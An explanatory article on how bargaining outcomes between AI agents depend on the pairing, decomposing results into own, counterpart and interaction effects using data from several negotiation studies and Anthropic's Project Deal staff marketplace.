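# Pairing effects between AI agents in bargaining and transactions

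## How the outcome of a bargain can depend on the pair

Software now does some of the haggling that people used to do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers. An agent here means a language model with a goal, a role such as buyer or seller, and the authority to make and accept offers. When both sides of a sale use an agent, whether they reach a deal, and at what price, can depend on which two agents are paired.

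People often use "pairing effect" loosely for any change in an agent's result that depends on its counterpart, the agent on the other side. The term then covers two different effects. An agent may be tough on everybody, so that any agent that bargains with it does badly. Or two particular agents may do unusually well or badly together, in a way that nobody could predict from how each does with others. Telling these effects apart takes a little arithmetic and the right kind of experiment.

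### Two limits and the gap between them

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) illustrates haggling with a used laptop. The seller will accept no less than $900, and the buyer will pay no more than $1,200. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and each agent knows only its own. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no sale. The $300 gap is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. The seller opens at $1,400, the buyer offers $950, the seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts. Each side gains $150 relative to its limit.

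Write *b* for the buyer's limit, *s* for the seller's and *p* for the price. The part of the surplus that goes to the buyer is then

buyer share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

which at $1,050 is 150/300, or 50 percent. If the buyer had taken the $1,150 offer, its share would have been 17 percent. Some meetings have no surplus at all. Put the buyer's limit at $850 and the seller's at $1,100, and any sale costs at least one side money, so the right result is for the agents to walk away.

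Experimenters can measure whether the agents in a bargain made a deal, how much surplus they created, and who got it. When price is the only thing to settle, the two sides' limits fix the surplus in advance, and a pair creates all of it or none. When there are several terms, the surplus can also depend on which terms the pair agrees to. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on exercises from business-school negotiation courses, including a job offer with several terms. If the candidate cares mostly about location and the recruiter mostly about the start date, they can increase the surplus by each giving way on the term that matters less to them. Negotiation teachers call this creating value, as opposed to claiming it. Efficiency is the surplus a pair achieves as a percentage of the most it could have achieved, counting only what each side gains over walking away.

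A model that keeps a large share of the surplus can still miss sales. In the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 73 percent of the surplus on average as a seller, the second-highest share among five models. It also missed about 8 percent of possible sales, while OpenAI's o3 kept more of the surplus and missed about 4 percent. Prices alone would not show the missed sales, because a failed bargain has no price.

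### Model, persona and capability

A model is only the trained network, and the same network can bargain in many ways, so saying that one model is better than another does not fully explain these outcomes. A model's persona is the disposition it shows in bargaining, whether that comes from training or from written instructions. Its capability is how well it does on tasks in general.

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 units of a made-up currency and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. They wrote instructions for six personalities, such as competitive, cunning and altruistic, and added a control with no personality. Averaged over the models, competitive sellers got a price of about 56, altruistic sellers about 44, and control sellers between 47 and 48. The same models were used for every personality,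 so capability cannot explain the gap.

Even a control model, which has not been told how to behave, has habits from its training. Liang and Xu gave nine models the same set of prompts, with no personality specified, and had each model bargain with a copy of itself. Buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus among OpenAI's models and 70 percent among Alibaba's Qwen models. The experiment cannot show what in the training produced the difference.

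A model's capability also doesn't determine its persona. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, though they are further apart in mathematics. As a seller, GPT-4 Turbo got a price above the midpoint of 50 in 8 percent of its bargains, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 60 percent. These are old models, and the exact figures matter less than how much a ranking by capability can differ from a ranking by bargaining results.

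### Hard and soft bargainers

Which of two agents does better can depend on their opponent. In a hypothetical example, two agents have ten units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each bargains either hard or soft. Two hard bargainers run out of time and get nothing. When a hard bargainer meets a soft one, the hard one gets 7 and the soft one gets 3. Two soft bargainers get 5 each. A hard bargainer therefore does better than a soft one against a soft opponent (7 versus 5), but worse against a hard opponent (0 versus 3).

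| Units received by | against a hard agent | against a soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| a hard agent | 0 | 7 |
| a soft agent | 3 | 5 |

Which is the better bargainer? One way to find out is self-pairing, where both sides run the same model or persona. Soft agents then get 5 each and hard agents get 0, so soft comes first. The other way is cross-pairing, where the two sides differ. Now the hard agent gets 7 and the soft agent 3, so hard comes first. Both tests report the table correctly. (Real agents with hostile instructions do sometimes fail to agree like the hard pair here.)

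To see what is going on, split each number into parts:

outcome = mean + own effect + counterpart effect + interaction

The own effect is the part of the outcome that an agent in a given role produces with every counterpart. The counterpart effect is the part that its counterpart would produce against anyone. The interaction is what remains. Psychologists have long used the same equation, which they call the social relations model, to study feelings and behaviour within groups. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* uses liking as an example. How much one person likes another is the sum of the group's average, how much the first person tends to like people, how likeable the other person is, and a remainder specific to the two of them.

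The mean of the four numbers in the table is 3.75. A hard agent averages 3.5 over its two possible counterparts, so its own effect is −0.25. An agent facing a hard agent averages 1.5, so the counterpart effect is −2.25. The mean and these two effects add up to 1.25, which is what two hard agents would each get if there were no interaction. They each get 0, so the interaction is −1.25. The other rows are calculated the same way.

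| Agent | Counterpart | Mean | Own effect | Counterpart effect | Interaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | hard | 3.75 | −0.25 | −2.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| hard | soft | 3.75 | −0.25 | +2.25 | +1.25 | 7 |
| soft | hard | 3.75 | +0.25 | −2.25 | +1.25 | 3 |
| soft | soft | 3.75 | +0.25 | +2.25 | −1.25 | 5 |

There is a shortcut for a table with two rows and two columns. Meeting a hard counterpart instead of a soft one costs a hard agent 7 units (0 − 7) and costs a soft agent 2 (3 − 5). The difference between those differences is

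0 − 7 − 3 + 5 = −5

If a hard counterpart lowered every agent's outcome by the same amount, the sum would be zero and there would be no interaction. Here the sum is far from zero. The counterpart effect is still the largest effect in the table, accounting for about three quarters of the variation among the four outcomes. The interaction accounts for most of the rest, and the own effect for hardly any. However, the own effect is an average over the field, the set of counterparts an agent happens to meet, so it would change with a different mix.

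### What an interaction is, and what it is not

The reversal between the two tests can occur without an interaction. Without the interactions, the example has only the mean and the two effects, and the outcomes are 1.25 for hard against hard, 5.75 for hard against soft, 1.75 for soft against hard and 6.25 for soft against soft. Self-pairing still puts soft first, by 6.25 to 1.25, and cross-pairing still puts hard first, by 5.75 to 1.75. The counterpart effect causes the reversal, because the benefit of facing a soft agent goes to a soft agent in self-pairing and to its hard opponent in cross-pairing. Such a reversal appears whenever the two agents differ more in their counterpart effects than in their own effects.

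Removing the interactions also removes the reason to choose an agent to suit the counterpart. In the original table, someone who expects a soft counterpart should send a hard agent (for 7 rather than 5), and someone who expects a hard counterpart should send a soft one (for 3 rather than 0). In the stripped version, the soft agent does half a unit better against either counterpart.

Now suppose that two hard bargainers always split the total evenly, so each gets 5 instead of 0. The sum becomes 5 − 7 − 3 + 5 = 0. An agent's takings still range from 3 to 7 depending on who is bargaining, but the own and counterpart effects explain them completely. The sum is always zero when there are two personas, their roles are interchangeable, and the agents always divide a fixed total in full, because each self-pairing must average half the total and each cross-pairing must add up to the whole. The interaction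 in the original example therefore comes entirely from the two hard bargainers' failure to make a deal. An interaction can also arise without failed deals if there are three or more personas (for example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) or if the buyer and seller roles are not interchangeable.

Bargains between real agents can show almost no interaction between buyer and seller. Bergemann and colleagues ran five models from 2025 as buyers and sellers in all 25 combinations, including each model against a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings of ordinary goods. The buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 12 to 62 percent. As a buyer, o3 took 61.8 percent from DeepSeek-V3 but only 32.3 percent from a copy of itself. Most of this difference reflects how the two models sell to any buyer, since DeepSeek-V3 gave away the most of any seller to each of the five buyers and o3 gave away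 the least. Adding o3's own effect as a buyer and each seller's counterpart effect to the mean of the published shares gives 60.6 percent against DeepSeek-V3 and 33.1 percent against the copy. The same calculation comes within about 4 percentage points of the actual buyer share in every combination, and interactions account for less than 2 percent of the variation among the 25 figures. A change of seller could therefore nearly double o3's share with almost no effect specific to the pair. However, these shares cover only completed deals, so they would not show whether two particular models tended to break off talks with each other.

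An interaction can also look small because the scale leaves little room for a larger one. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, studied a one-sided bargain in which a requester asks for money and a holder with $100 tries to keep it. They trained a small model to ask better and, separately, to refuse better, then paired each version of the requester with each version of the holder. Against the untrained holder, the untrained requester got 90.6 percent of the money and the trained requester got 99.0 percent. Against the trained holder, they got 0.0 and 2.1 percent. Training the requester therefore raised its share by 8.4 points against the untrained holder and 2.1 points against the trained one. The difference of 6.3 points is tiny compared with the effect of training the holder, which lowered the requester's share by more than 90 points. But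 the untrained requester had only 9.4 points left to gain against the untrained holder, and a game with more room for improvement might have produced a larger difference.

### What each kind of test can tell

Self-pairing, which papers also call self-play or mirror-play, shows whether two copies of an agent can reach a deal and how much of the possible surplus they achieve. In a job negotiation with several terms, run by Zhu and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 percent of the possible surplus on average and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75 percent, while pairs of business students achieved 87 percent. Self-pairing cannot show which agent would get the better of another, because replacing the model changes both sides at once, so its own effect, its counterpart effect and any interaction change together. When price is the only issue, the two sides' shares must also add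 up to 100 percent, so the test measures only how a model's buying compares with its selling. In tests by Bergemann and colleagues, the buyer got 32 percent when both sides were o3 and nearly 49 percent when both were DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 was a much weaker buyer than o3.

Cross-pairing, or cross-play, shows which agent takes more from the other. Liang and Xu remark that cross-pairing and self-pairing "measure different objects", and the example of the hard and soft bargainers supports this. A single cross-pairing can mislead, because one side may have had the easier role. When o3 bought from GPT-4.1, it took 55.5 percent of the surplus. When they swapped roles, o3 kept 80.4 percent as the seller. Sellers had the advantage in that market, so o3's lead is clear only in the average of the two directions, about 68 percent. Who speaks first can also matter, and Zhu and colleagues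 balanced speaking order as well as roles.

Role swapping still doesn't show whether o3 is strong or GPT-4.1 is weak, however many times the two models bargain. That requires testing them against other counterparts, usually in a round robin, where every agent meets every other, ideally in both roles. The advantage o3 has over GPT-4.1 is due to its own effect if o3 does well against everyone, or to the counterpart effect if everyone does well against GPT-4.1. An agent can also have quite different effects in different roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash was by far the worst buyer of the five but sold about as well as GPT-4.1.

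Repeating each pairing matters as much as covering many pairings. If each pair bargains only once, the effect of the particular matchup can't be separated from luck, even after accounting for each agent's own effect and its counterpart's. Sadab and colleagues had fifteen agents meet in 210 combinations of requester and holder, four or six times each, and estimated the luck from how much the repeats differed. The holder's identity accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the amount handed over, the requester's for 2 percent and the particular matchup for 3 percent. Nearly all the rest was variation between games played by the same two agents. The holder's share was large partly because of which agents were chosen. Without three holders that almost never gave anything away and two agents that the researchers had trained to persuade, the holder's share fell to 22 percent and the requester's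 rose to 4 percent. The study also didn't pair any agent with a copy of itself, so it cannot show how agents fare in that case.

This is harder to test with people, who have no copies and remember their earlier negotiations. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins to get around this. One set of twins negotiated with a series of counterparts while their siblings negotiated elsewhere with the counterparts' own twins, so each pairing was nearly repeated with fresh participants. The interaction between negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than the differences between individuals did. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023), in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, used a round robin in groups of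 four to study how people behaved instead of what they earned, and found that negotiators were strongly consistent from one partner to the next. So people may bargain in much the same style with everyone and still get results that depend on the match. Whether AI agents do the same is still an open question, and the results from the five models selling household goods are not enough to answer it.

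## Nine models bargaining with themselves and with rivals

The five models that traded household goods negotiated only a price. Liang and Xu gave nine models a harder problem, in which a badly designed contract destroys part of the surplus, and tested enough pairings to check again whether particular combinations matter. They ran 9,840 negotiations. In 2,160 of these, a model bargained with a copy of itself. In 1,440, the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another, and in 480 a stronger OpenAI model bargained with a weaker one. The remaining 5,760 repeat parts of the experiment with a change to the prompt, the retail price or some other condition.

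### A contract with hidden demand

Feng, Lai and Lu (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information*, worked out how two rational firms would play this game. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit. A buyer resells it at $60, but must order before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold units are worth nothing. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller thinks the two are equally likely.

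The quantity ordered determines the surplus. One more unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if somebody buys it, so it is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is at least one half. Demand is as likely to be above its average as below it, so the best order is the average, which is 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low. A low-demand buyer with 40 units can expect about $2,161 in sales, since demand will sometimes fall short. The units cost $1,200 to make, which leaves a surplus of $961. Any payment between $1,200 and $2,161 gives both sides a profit. If demand is high, the best order creates more than twice as much surplus.

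A high-demand buyer would therefore like to pass for a low-demand one, because a seller that thinks there is only $961 to share will ask for less. But to do so, the buyer must place a small order and lose sales. A low-demand buyer can prove that its demand is low by ordering even less than it should, which would cost a high-demand buyer more. Economists call this signalling. A seller can also screen buyers by making an offer that only one kind would accept.

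The agents take turns making offers, each with a written message, for up to ten rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing. Delay also reduces their profit. Each agent has a patience number between 0 and 1, known to both agents, and its profit is multiplied by that number once for every round after the first. A deal in round three is worth 81 percent of the same deal in round one to an agent with a patience of 0.9, and 16 percent to an agent with a patience of 0.4.

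These numbers determine how rational bargainers would divide the surplus. Suppose for a moment that the seller knows the buyer's demand and that offers can go on indefinitely. Write *v*<sub>B</sub> for the share a buyer gets when it is the buyer's turn to propose, *v*<sub>S</sub> for the share a seller gets when it is the seller's turn, and *δ*<sub>B</sub> and *δ*<sub>S</sub> for their patience. A buyer only needs to offer the seller what the seller could get by waiting one round, and a seller can reason in the same way:

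*v*<sub>B</sub> = 1 − *δ*<sub>S</sub>*v*<sub>S</sub>  and  *v*<sub>S</sub> = 1 − *δ*<sub>B</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub>

Together these give

*v*<sub>B</sub> = (1 − *δ*<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − *δ*<sub>B</sub>*δ*<sub>S</sub>)

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, a buyer who makes the first offer gets 53 percent of the surplus. The buyer's share rises to 94 percent if the seller's patience drops to 0.4, and falls to 16 percent if the buyer's patience drops to 0.4 instead. Hidden demand complicates the calculation, but the more patient side still gets most of the surplus. Feng and colleagues solved the version in which the seller makes the first offer, and Liang and Xu solved the one in which the buyer does. Agents that followed these solutions would agree after 1.25 rounds on average and waste almost nothing.

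Each agent received written instructions, called a prompt, that contained all the formulas but not the best strategy. Every pairing played each of 16 versions of the game (two levels of demand, either side opening, and four combinations of patience) 15 times, so each average covers 240 negotiations. A separate language model read the transcripts and extracted the final terms. When a second model, from a different company, did the same for 300 negotiations, the two disagreed about only one payment.

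### Almost all the surplus, but slowly

When the nine models bargained with copies of themselves, they made a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible surplus. They lost 2.9 percentage points to poor choices of quantity, 1.1 to failed negotiations and 0.6 to loss-making contracts.

Average efficiency rose with capability. Liang and Xu sorted each company's models into three tiers, and efficiency averaged 98.9 percent for the flagships, 96.4 percent for the middle tier and 91.0 percent for the lowest. GPT-4o-mini (84.6 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (89.8 percent) pulled down the lowest tier's average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same tier, reached 98.7 percent, the same as Alibaba's flagship. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They are also the oldest, so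 the experiment can't show whether their age or the lack of a reasoning mode held them back.

The same two models signed nearly all the loss-making contracts. The prompts told agents never to accept a negative profit, yet one side did so in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7 percent for one middle-tier Qwen model and zero for the other five. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, and wrote in its private notes that this left a small profit. A seller offered 45 units for $900 although they cost $1,350 to make. Buyers made 109 of the 138 mistakes, perhaps because a seller can calculate its cost by multiplying the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to estimate uncertain sales.

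Every model was slower than the benchmark, with an average of 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. When profits are discounted using the patience numbers, the agents keep only 66 percent of the possible surplus. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, drops from 98.7 percent to 50.8 percent, below all the bottom-tier models. How much this matters depends on how long a round takes in practice. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm that lets them run unattended loses little, but a firm that has a manager approve every offer could lose a lot. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

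### Patience as a setting in the prompt

More patient agents took a larger share of the surplus, but the effect was smaller than theory predicts. When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, buyers took 71 percent on average, and with the values reversed they took 40 percent. The predicted shares were 91 and 13 percent. Smaller differences in patience had almost no effect. Lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 against a seller at 0.9 should have cut the buyer's share by about half, but it stayed at 51 percent.

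Liang and Xu report that when models bargain with themselves, patience, the model's tier, the level of demand and who opens together explain 15 percent of the variation in buyer share from one deal to the next. Patience accounts for 90 percent of that explained variation, or about 14 percent of the total. The four factors do not include which model is bargaining or which company made it.

The published averages allow a rough comparison between patience and the choice of model. Across all completed self-paired deals, buyer share has a standard deviation of 35.6 points, which makes a variance of about 1,270. The variance among the nine models' averages is about 250, and among the four patience settings about 120. By this reckoning the choice of model explains about 20 percent of the variation and patience about 10 percent. (Patience comes out lower than before because these figures include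 the loss-making deals, which Liang and Xu left out of their calculation.)

Still, a firm can write any patience number it likes in the prompt, whatever its real cost of delay, and in this experiment the counterpart sees the number and has no reason to doubt it. Liang and Xu varied one side's number while holding the other's at 0.9, and calculated what the resulting deals would be worth to a firm whose true patience was 0.9. On average, all nine models did best as sellers with the true number, but five did better as buyers with a lower one. GPT-4o-mini gained about $278 a negotiation and GPT-5-mini about $234 when their prompts put their patience at 0.7. For a firm whose true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers when the prompt overstated it as 0.9.

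At a true patience of 0.9, choosing the number well gained buyers $75 on average and sellers $18. These figures are probably too high, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings in each situation after seeing the results, so the measured gain could never be negative. In a real negotiation, the counterpart might also not believe the number or not know it.

### Three flagships in nine pairings

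Combining the flagships' cross-pairings with their self-pairings gives a complete table. The entries are average buyer shares in percent.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 | 78.9 |
| Average | 49.1 | 62.4 | 70.6 | 60.7 |

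In every row, Qwen takes the most as a buyer, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2. As a seller, Qwen gives away far more than the other two, whoever the buyer is.

Liang and Xu do not separate own effects, counterpart effects and interactions, but these can be calculated from their averages with the same arithmetic as for the hard and soft bargainers. For buyers, the own effects are −11.6 points for GPT-5.2, +1.7 for Gemini and +9.9 for Qwen. The counterpart effects of the sellers are −10.3 for GPT-5.2, −8.0 for Gemini and +18.2 for Qwen. When Gemini buys from Qwen, for example, the mean and the two effects add up to 60.7 + 1.7 + 18.2 = 80.6 percent, and the actual share is 79.0. All nine sums come within 2.6 points of the actual figure. The seller's identity accounts for about 67 percent of the variation among the nine entries, the buyer's for 32 percent and the interaction for 1 percent.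 Even that 1 percent may be mostly chance, because single deals between flagships vary so much (the standard deviation is about 30 points) that an average over 240 of them could easily be off by 2 points.

Nearly all of the 67 percent is due to Qwen, so it doesn't show that sellers generally matter twice as much as buyers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini differ by only about 2 points as sellers, while Qwen is more than 26 points softer than either. Without the Qwen seller, the buyer's identity would account for 96 percent of the variation and the seller's for 2 percent. How much each side matters depends on which models are included, as it did when Sadab and colleagues left out the holders that almost never gave anything away.

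A stricter check is to predict the three self-pairings using only the six cross-pairings. GPT-5.2 took 66.4 percent when it bought from Qwen. When both bought from Gemini, Qwen took 18.2 points more than GPT-5.2. If these differences add up, Qwen should take 84.6 percent when it buys from itself. The same calculation with Gemini in place of GPT-5.2 gives 83.8 percent. The actual figure is 91.4 percent. For GPT-5.2, the prediction is 41.3 percent and the actual figure is 37.9. For Gemini, they are 56.0 and 53.9. So a model's results against rivals predict its results against a copy fairly well. The extra 7 points when Qwen meets Qwen are the closest the table comes to showing an effect specific to one pair.

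Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining advantage is "relational, not intrinsic". This is partly right, because nobody could predict a model's share without knowing its role and its counterpart. GPT-5.2 gets 37.9 percent of the surplus when it buys from its own copy and 66.4 percent when it buys from Qwen. But there is little sign that two models bring out something in each other that neither shows elsewhere, which "relational" also suggests. Gemini splits the surplus almost evenly with itself, which Liang and Xu attribute to aggressive tactics that cancel out when both sides use them. Adding the separate effects of a fairly good buyer and a fairly tough seller explains the even split just as well.

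Liang and Xu measure the importance of the match by swapping roles within a pair, but this can also make two models look more alike than they are. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen swap roles, the buyer's share changes by only 7.3 points, less than in either of the other two pairs, even though these two models differ the most. Qwen takes 21.5 points more than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and gives away 28.5 points more as a seller, and these differences mostly cancel in a swap.

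### How the better buyer gets the lower average

Liang and Xu average each flagship's results as a buyer over its pairings with the other two flagships, which puts Gemini first at 66.7 percent, followed by Qwen at 60.2 and GPT-5.2 at 54.7. But Qwen took more than Gemini from each of the three sellers: 59.1 against 54.3 percent from GPT-5.2, 61.2 against 53.9 from Gemini, and 91.4 against 79.0 from Qwen.

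The averages show the opposite because the two buyers did not face the same sellers. A cross-pairing average excludes a model's deals with its own copy, so Gemini's average includes buying from Qwen, the most lenient seller, and Qwen's does not. GPT-5.2 is the only seller in both averages, and Qwen leads by 4.8 points when buying from it.

Qwen is still ahead by about 5 points against each seller when the self-pairings are replaced with predictions from the cross-pairings. This check matters because two of Qwen's three wins involve a self-pairing, and models may treat their copies differently.

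Averages for sellers have the same flaw, which can affect any ranking that averages results against different sets of opponents. In cross-pairings, Gemini keeps 47.9 percent as a seller and GPT-5.2 keeps 43.3 percent. Over all three buyers, the order reverses, with GPT-5.2 keeping 49.6 percent and Gemini 47.3 percent. This happens because GPT-5.2 is the weakest buyer, and Gemini's cross-pairing average includes selling to it while GPT-5.2's does not.

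Qwen is the best buyer of the three but the worst seller, so it isn't the best choice for someone who doesn't know which role the agent will have. Averaged over both roles, Gemini gets about 56 percent against GPT-5.2 and about 59 percent against Qwen.

Qwen's lead as a buyer also depends on how much delay costs. It needed more rounds than Gemini with every seller, for instance 4.7 instead of 3.3 when buying from Gemini. If each round took 10 percent off the profit, the two buyers' average profits would be within about 5 percent of each other, whichever model was selling. At 30 percent a round, Gemini would be ahead against all three. (This is a rough calculation from average profits and average numbers of rounds.)

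### A stronger and a weaker model from the same company

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini give a different picture. The entries are again buyer shares in percent.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 41.9 |

The more capable model does better in both roles, whichever model it faces, but the size of its advantage depends on the counterpart. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 gets 2.7 points more than GPT-5-mini from the strong seller and 10.4 points more from the weak one. This 7.7-point difference is an interaction, and it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation among the four averages, compared with 66 percent for the seller's identity and 25 percent for the buyer's. If each average could be off by 2 points, the interaction, which is calculated from all four, could be off by about 4, so it is probably not due to chance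 alone.

GPT-5.2 is the better buyer in both cases, so this interaction affects only how much the upgrade is worth. With the hard and soft bargainers, the right agent to send depended on the counterpart. A firm that pays extra for the stronger model gets little in return if the seller has bought it too.

GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out longer. When it sold to GPT-5-mini, talks lasted 2.46 rounds on average and it made $931 a deal. With the roles reversed, talks lasted 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini made $680. The interaction may arise because a seller that holds out for most of the surplus leaves a skilled buyer little to win, but this is only a guess.

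Capability does not reliably predict bargaining results when the models come from different companies. GPT-5-mini kept 47.7 percent of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2, while Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 33.6 percent when selling to the same buyer. This is a reason not to generalise from experiments on one company's models, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, a marketplace for its employees in which stronger Claude models got better terms than weaker ones.

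### When the combination changes the surplus itself

The particular combination of agents affects how much surplus they create more than it affects how they divide it. With GPT-5.2 or Gemini as the seller, efficiency was between 97.9 and 99.8 percent for every buyer. With Qwen as the seller, efficiency was 98.7 percent when the buyer was another Qwen, 94.0 percent with Gemini and 91.9 percent with GPT-5.2.

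Liang and Xu attribute these losses to Qwen's inefficiency as a seller and not to its counterparts, but Qwen lost almost nothing when it sold to a copy of itself. It also signed no loss-making contracts with its copy, while all three in the cross-pairings came from Qwen selling to a rival. When the nine efficiency figures are split in the same way as the buyer shares, the interaction accounts for 27 percent of the variation, compared with 1 percent for the shares. The amounts are modest, with a difference of about $100 a contract between Qwen's best and worst buyers. The losses may be partly due to speed. When Qwen was selling, it reached agreement in 2.2 to 2.4 rounds with rivals and 3.75 with its copy, so the faster pairs may have settled before they found the right quantity.

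The same contrast appears in the simpler game that Bergemann and colleagues ran with five other models. The seller's identity accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in buyer shares and the buyer's for 38 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the interaction. But the interaction accounts for 21 percent of the variation in the percentage of possible deals completed, more than five times the amount expected by chance with 400 bargains per combination. DeepSeek-V3 as a buyer closed 98.8 percent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and 87.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of 11.3 points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer, the same change of seller made a difference of only 2.3 points.

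In both experiments, a model was about equally tough with every counterpart, but its success in reaching a good agreement depended more on which counterpart it faced. Two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule, though they used different games and different models. If the rule holds, a firm could estimate the share a new model would get from any counterpart by testing it against two or three known ones. The firm would still have to test a specific pair to find out how many deals it would miss or how much surplus it would waste.

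### How far the provider profiles can be trusted

OpenAI's models and Alibaba's differed most in how much buyers took from their own copies, and Google's fell in between, with an average of 50 percent. Liang and Xu call these patterns bargaining profiles, and their tests show that neither persuasive language nor the patience numbers can be the main source. When they removed the written messages so that agents could exchange only numbers, Qwen3-Max buyers still took 91.0 percent from their copies, almost exactly as before. When they removed every mention of patience from the prompts, the averages for OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were 40, 49 and 73 percent, compared with 32, 51 and 70 percent in the matching part of the main experiment.

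A company's name is still a poor guide to how its weaker models bargain. Qwen's buyer share ranges from 91.4 percent for the flagship to 52.7 percent for the smallest model, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to $120, which tripled the margin on each unit, GPT-4o-mini's buyer share rose from 39.8 to 67.1 percent. GPT-5.2's rose only from 37.9 to 40.7 percent, which could be chance.

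The agents' private notes give some idea of how the flagships differ. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned explicitly about patience and claimed between 82 and 92 percent of the surplus in its first offer. GPT-5.2 wrote about fair splits and covering its costs, and Qwen3-Max, as a seller, tended to propose its cost plus a margin. The notes don't explain where these personas came from. Training data, the behaviour each company rewarded and its safety training are possible sources, and separating their effects would require training the same model in several ways.

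The prompts may also have contributed, because the buyer's has a heading about its "private advantage" and the seller's has one about its "information disadvantage". A model that is strongly influenced by these labels could concede more as a seller here than it would under neutral instructions. Liang and Xu therefore present the shares as behaviour under one set of prompts, not as fixed traits. They also expect the figures and rankings to change as companies update their models, and newer models have already superseded all three flagships.

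## Stronger and weaker Claude agents in Anthropic's staff markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used things that people owned and wanted to sell, whereas no goods changed hands in the experiments covered so far. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let agents buy and sell for them, and a lottery decided who got a weaker model. The lottery makes this a good test of whether a more capable agent gets better deals, but the agents chose whom to deal with, so it is a poorer test of whether particular pairings matter.

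### A classified market run by agents

Each employee first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Everyone had $100 to spend. Afterwards, the company gave each employee a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

The market ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents' owners could not step in. In one exchange, the seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike that needed repair, and the buyer's agent offered $55. The seller's agent then proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

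Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its deals decided which goods people exchanged. Participants learned which market was real only after they had filled in a survey. The agents made 186 deals in the real market, worth just over $4,000 in total, and 782 deals across all four. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05.

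### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic compared each person's results in the two mixed markets and estimates that an Opus agent completed 2.07 more deals than a Haiku agent would have (p = 0.001, meaning that a difference this large would occur about once in a thousand times if the models were equally good). That is a big difference, since the average agent took part in between five and six deals per market. The evidence is weaker for sales alone. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, but chance could explain this (p = 0.057).

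Opus also got better prices. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other, and they sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller (p = 0.011). A broader analysis of all 782 deals compared prices for the same item across markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers (p = 0.030), and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (p = 0.015). These p-values imply 95 percent ranges of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's gain and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's. Opus fairly clearly did better in both roles, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

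If these two estimates are right, giving both sides Opus instead of Haiku raises the price by only 23 cents, because the effects of the stronger seller and the stronger buyer nearly cancel out. Any gain Opus makes on price comes at the other party's expense. The same item would cost $5.13 more, a quarter of the mean price, when Haiku buys from Opus than when Opus buys from Haiku. An own effect and a counterpart effect in the same direction are enough to produce this gap, without any interaction between them.

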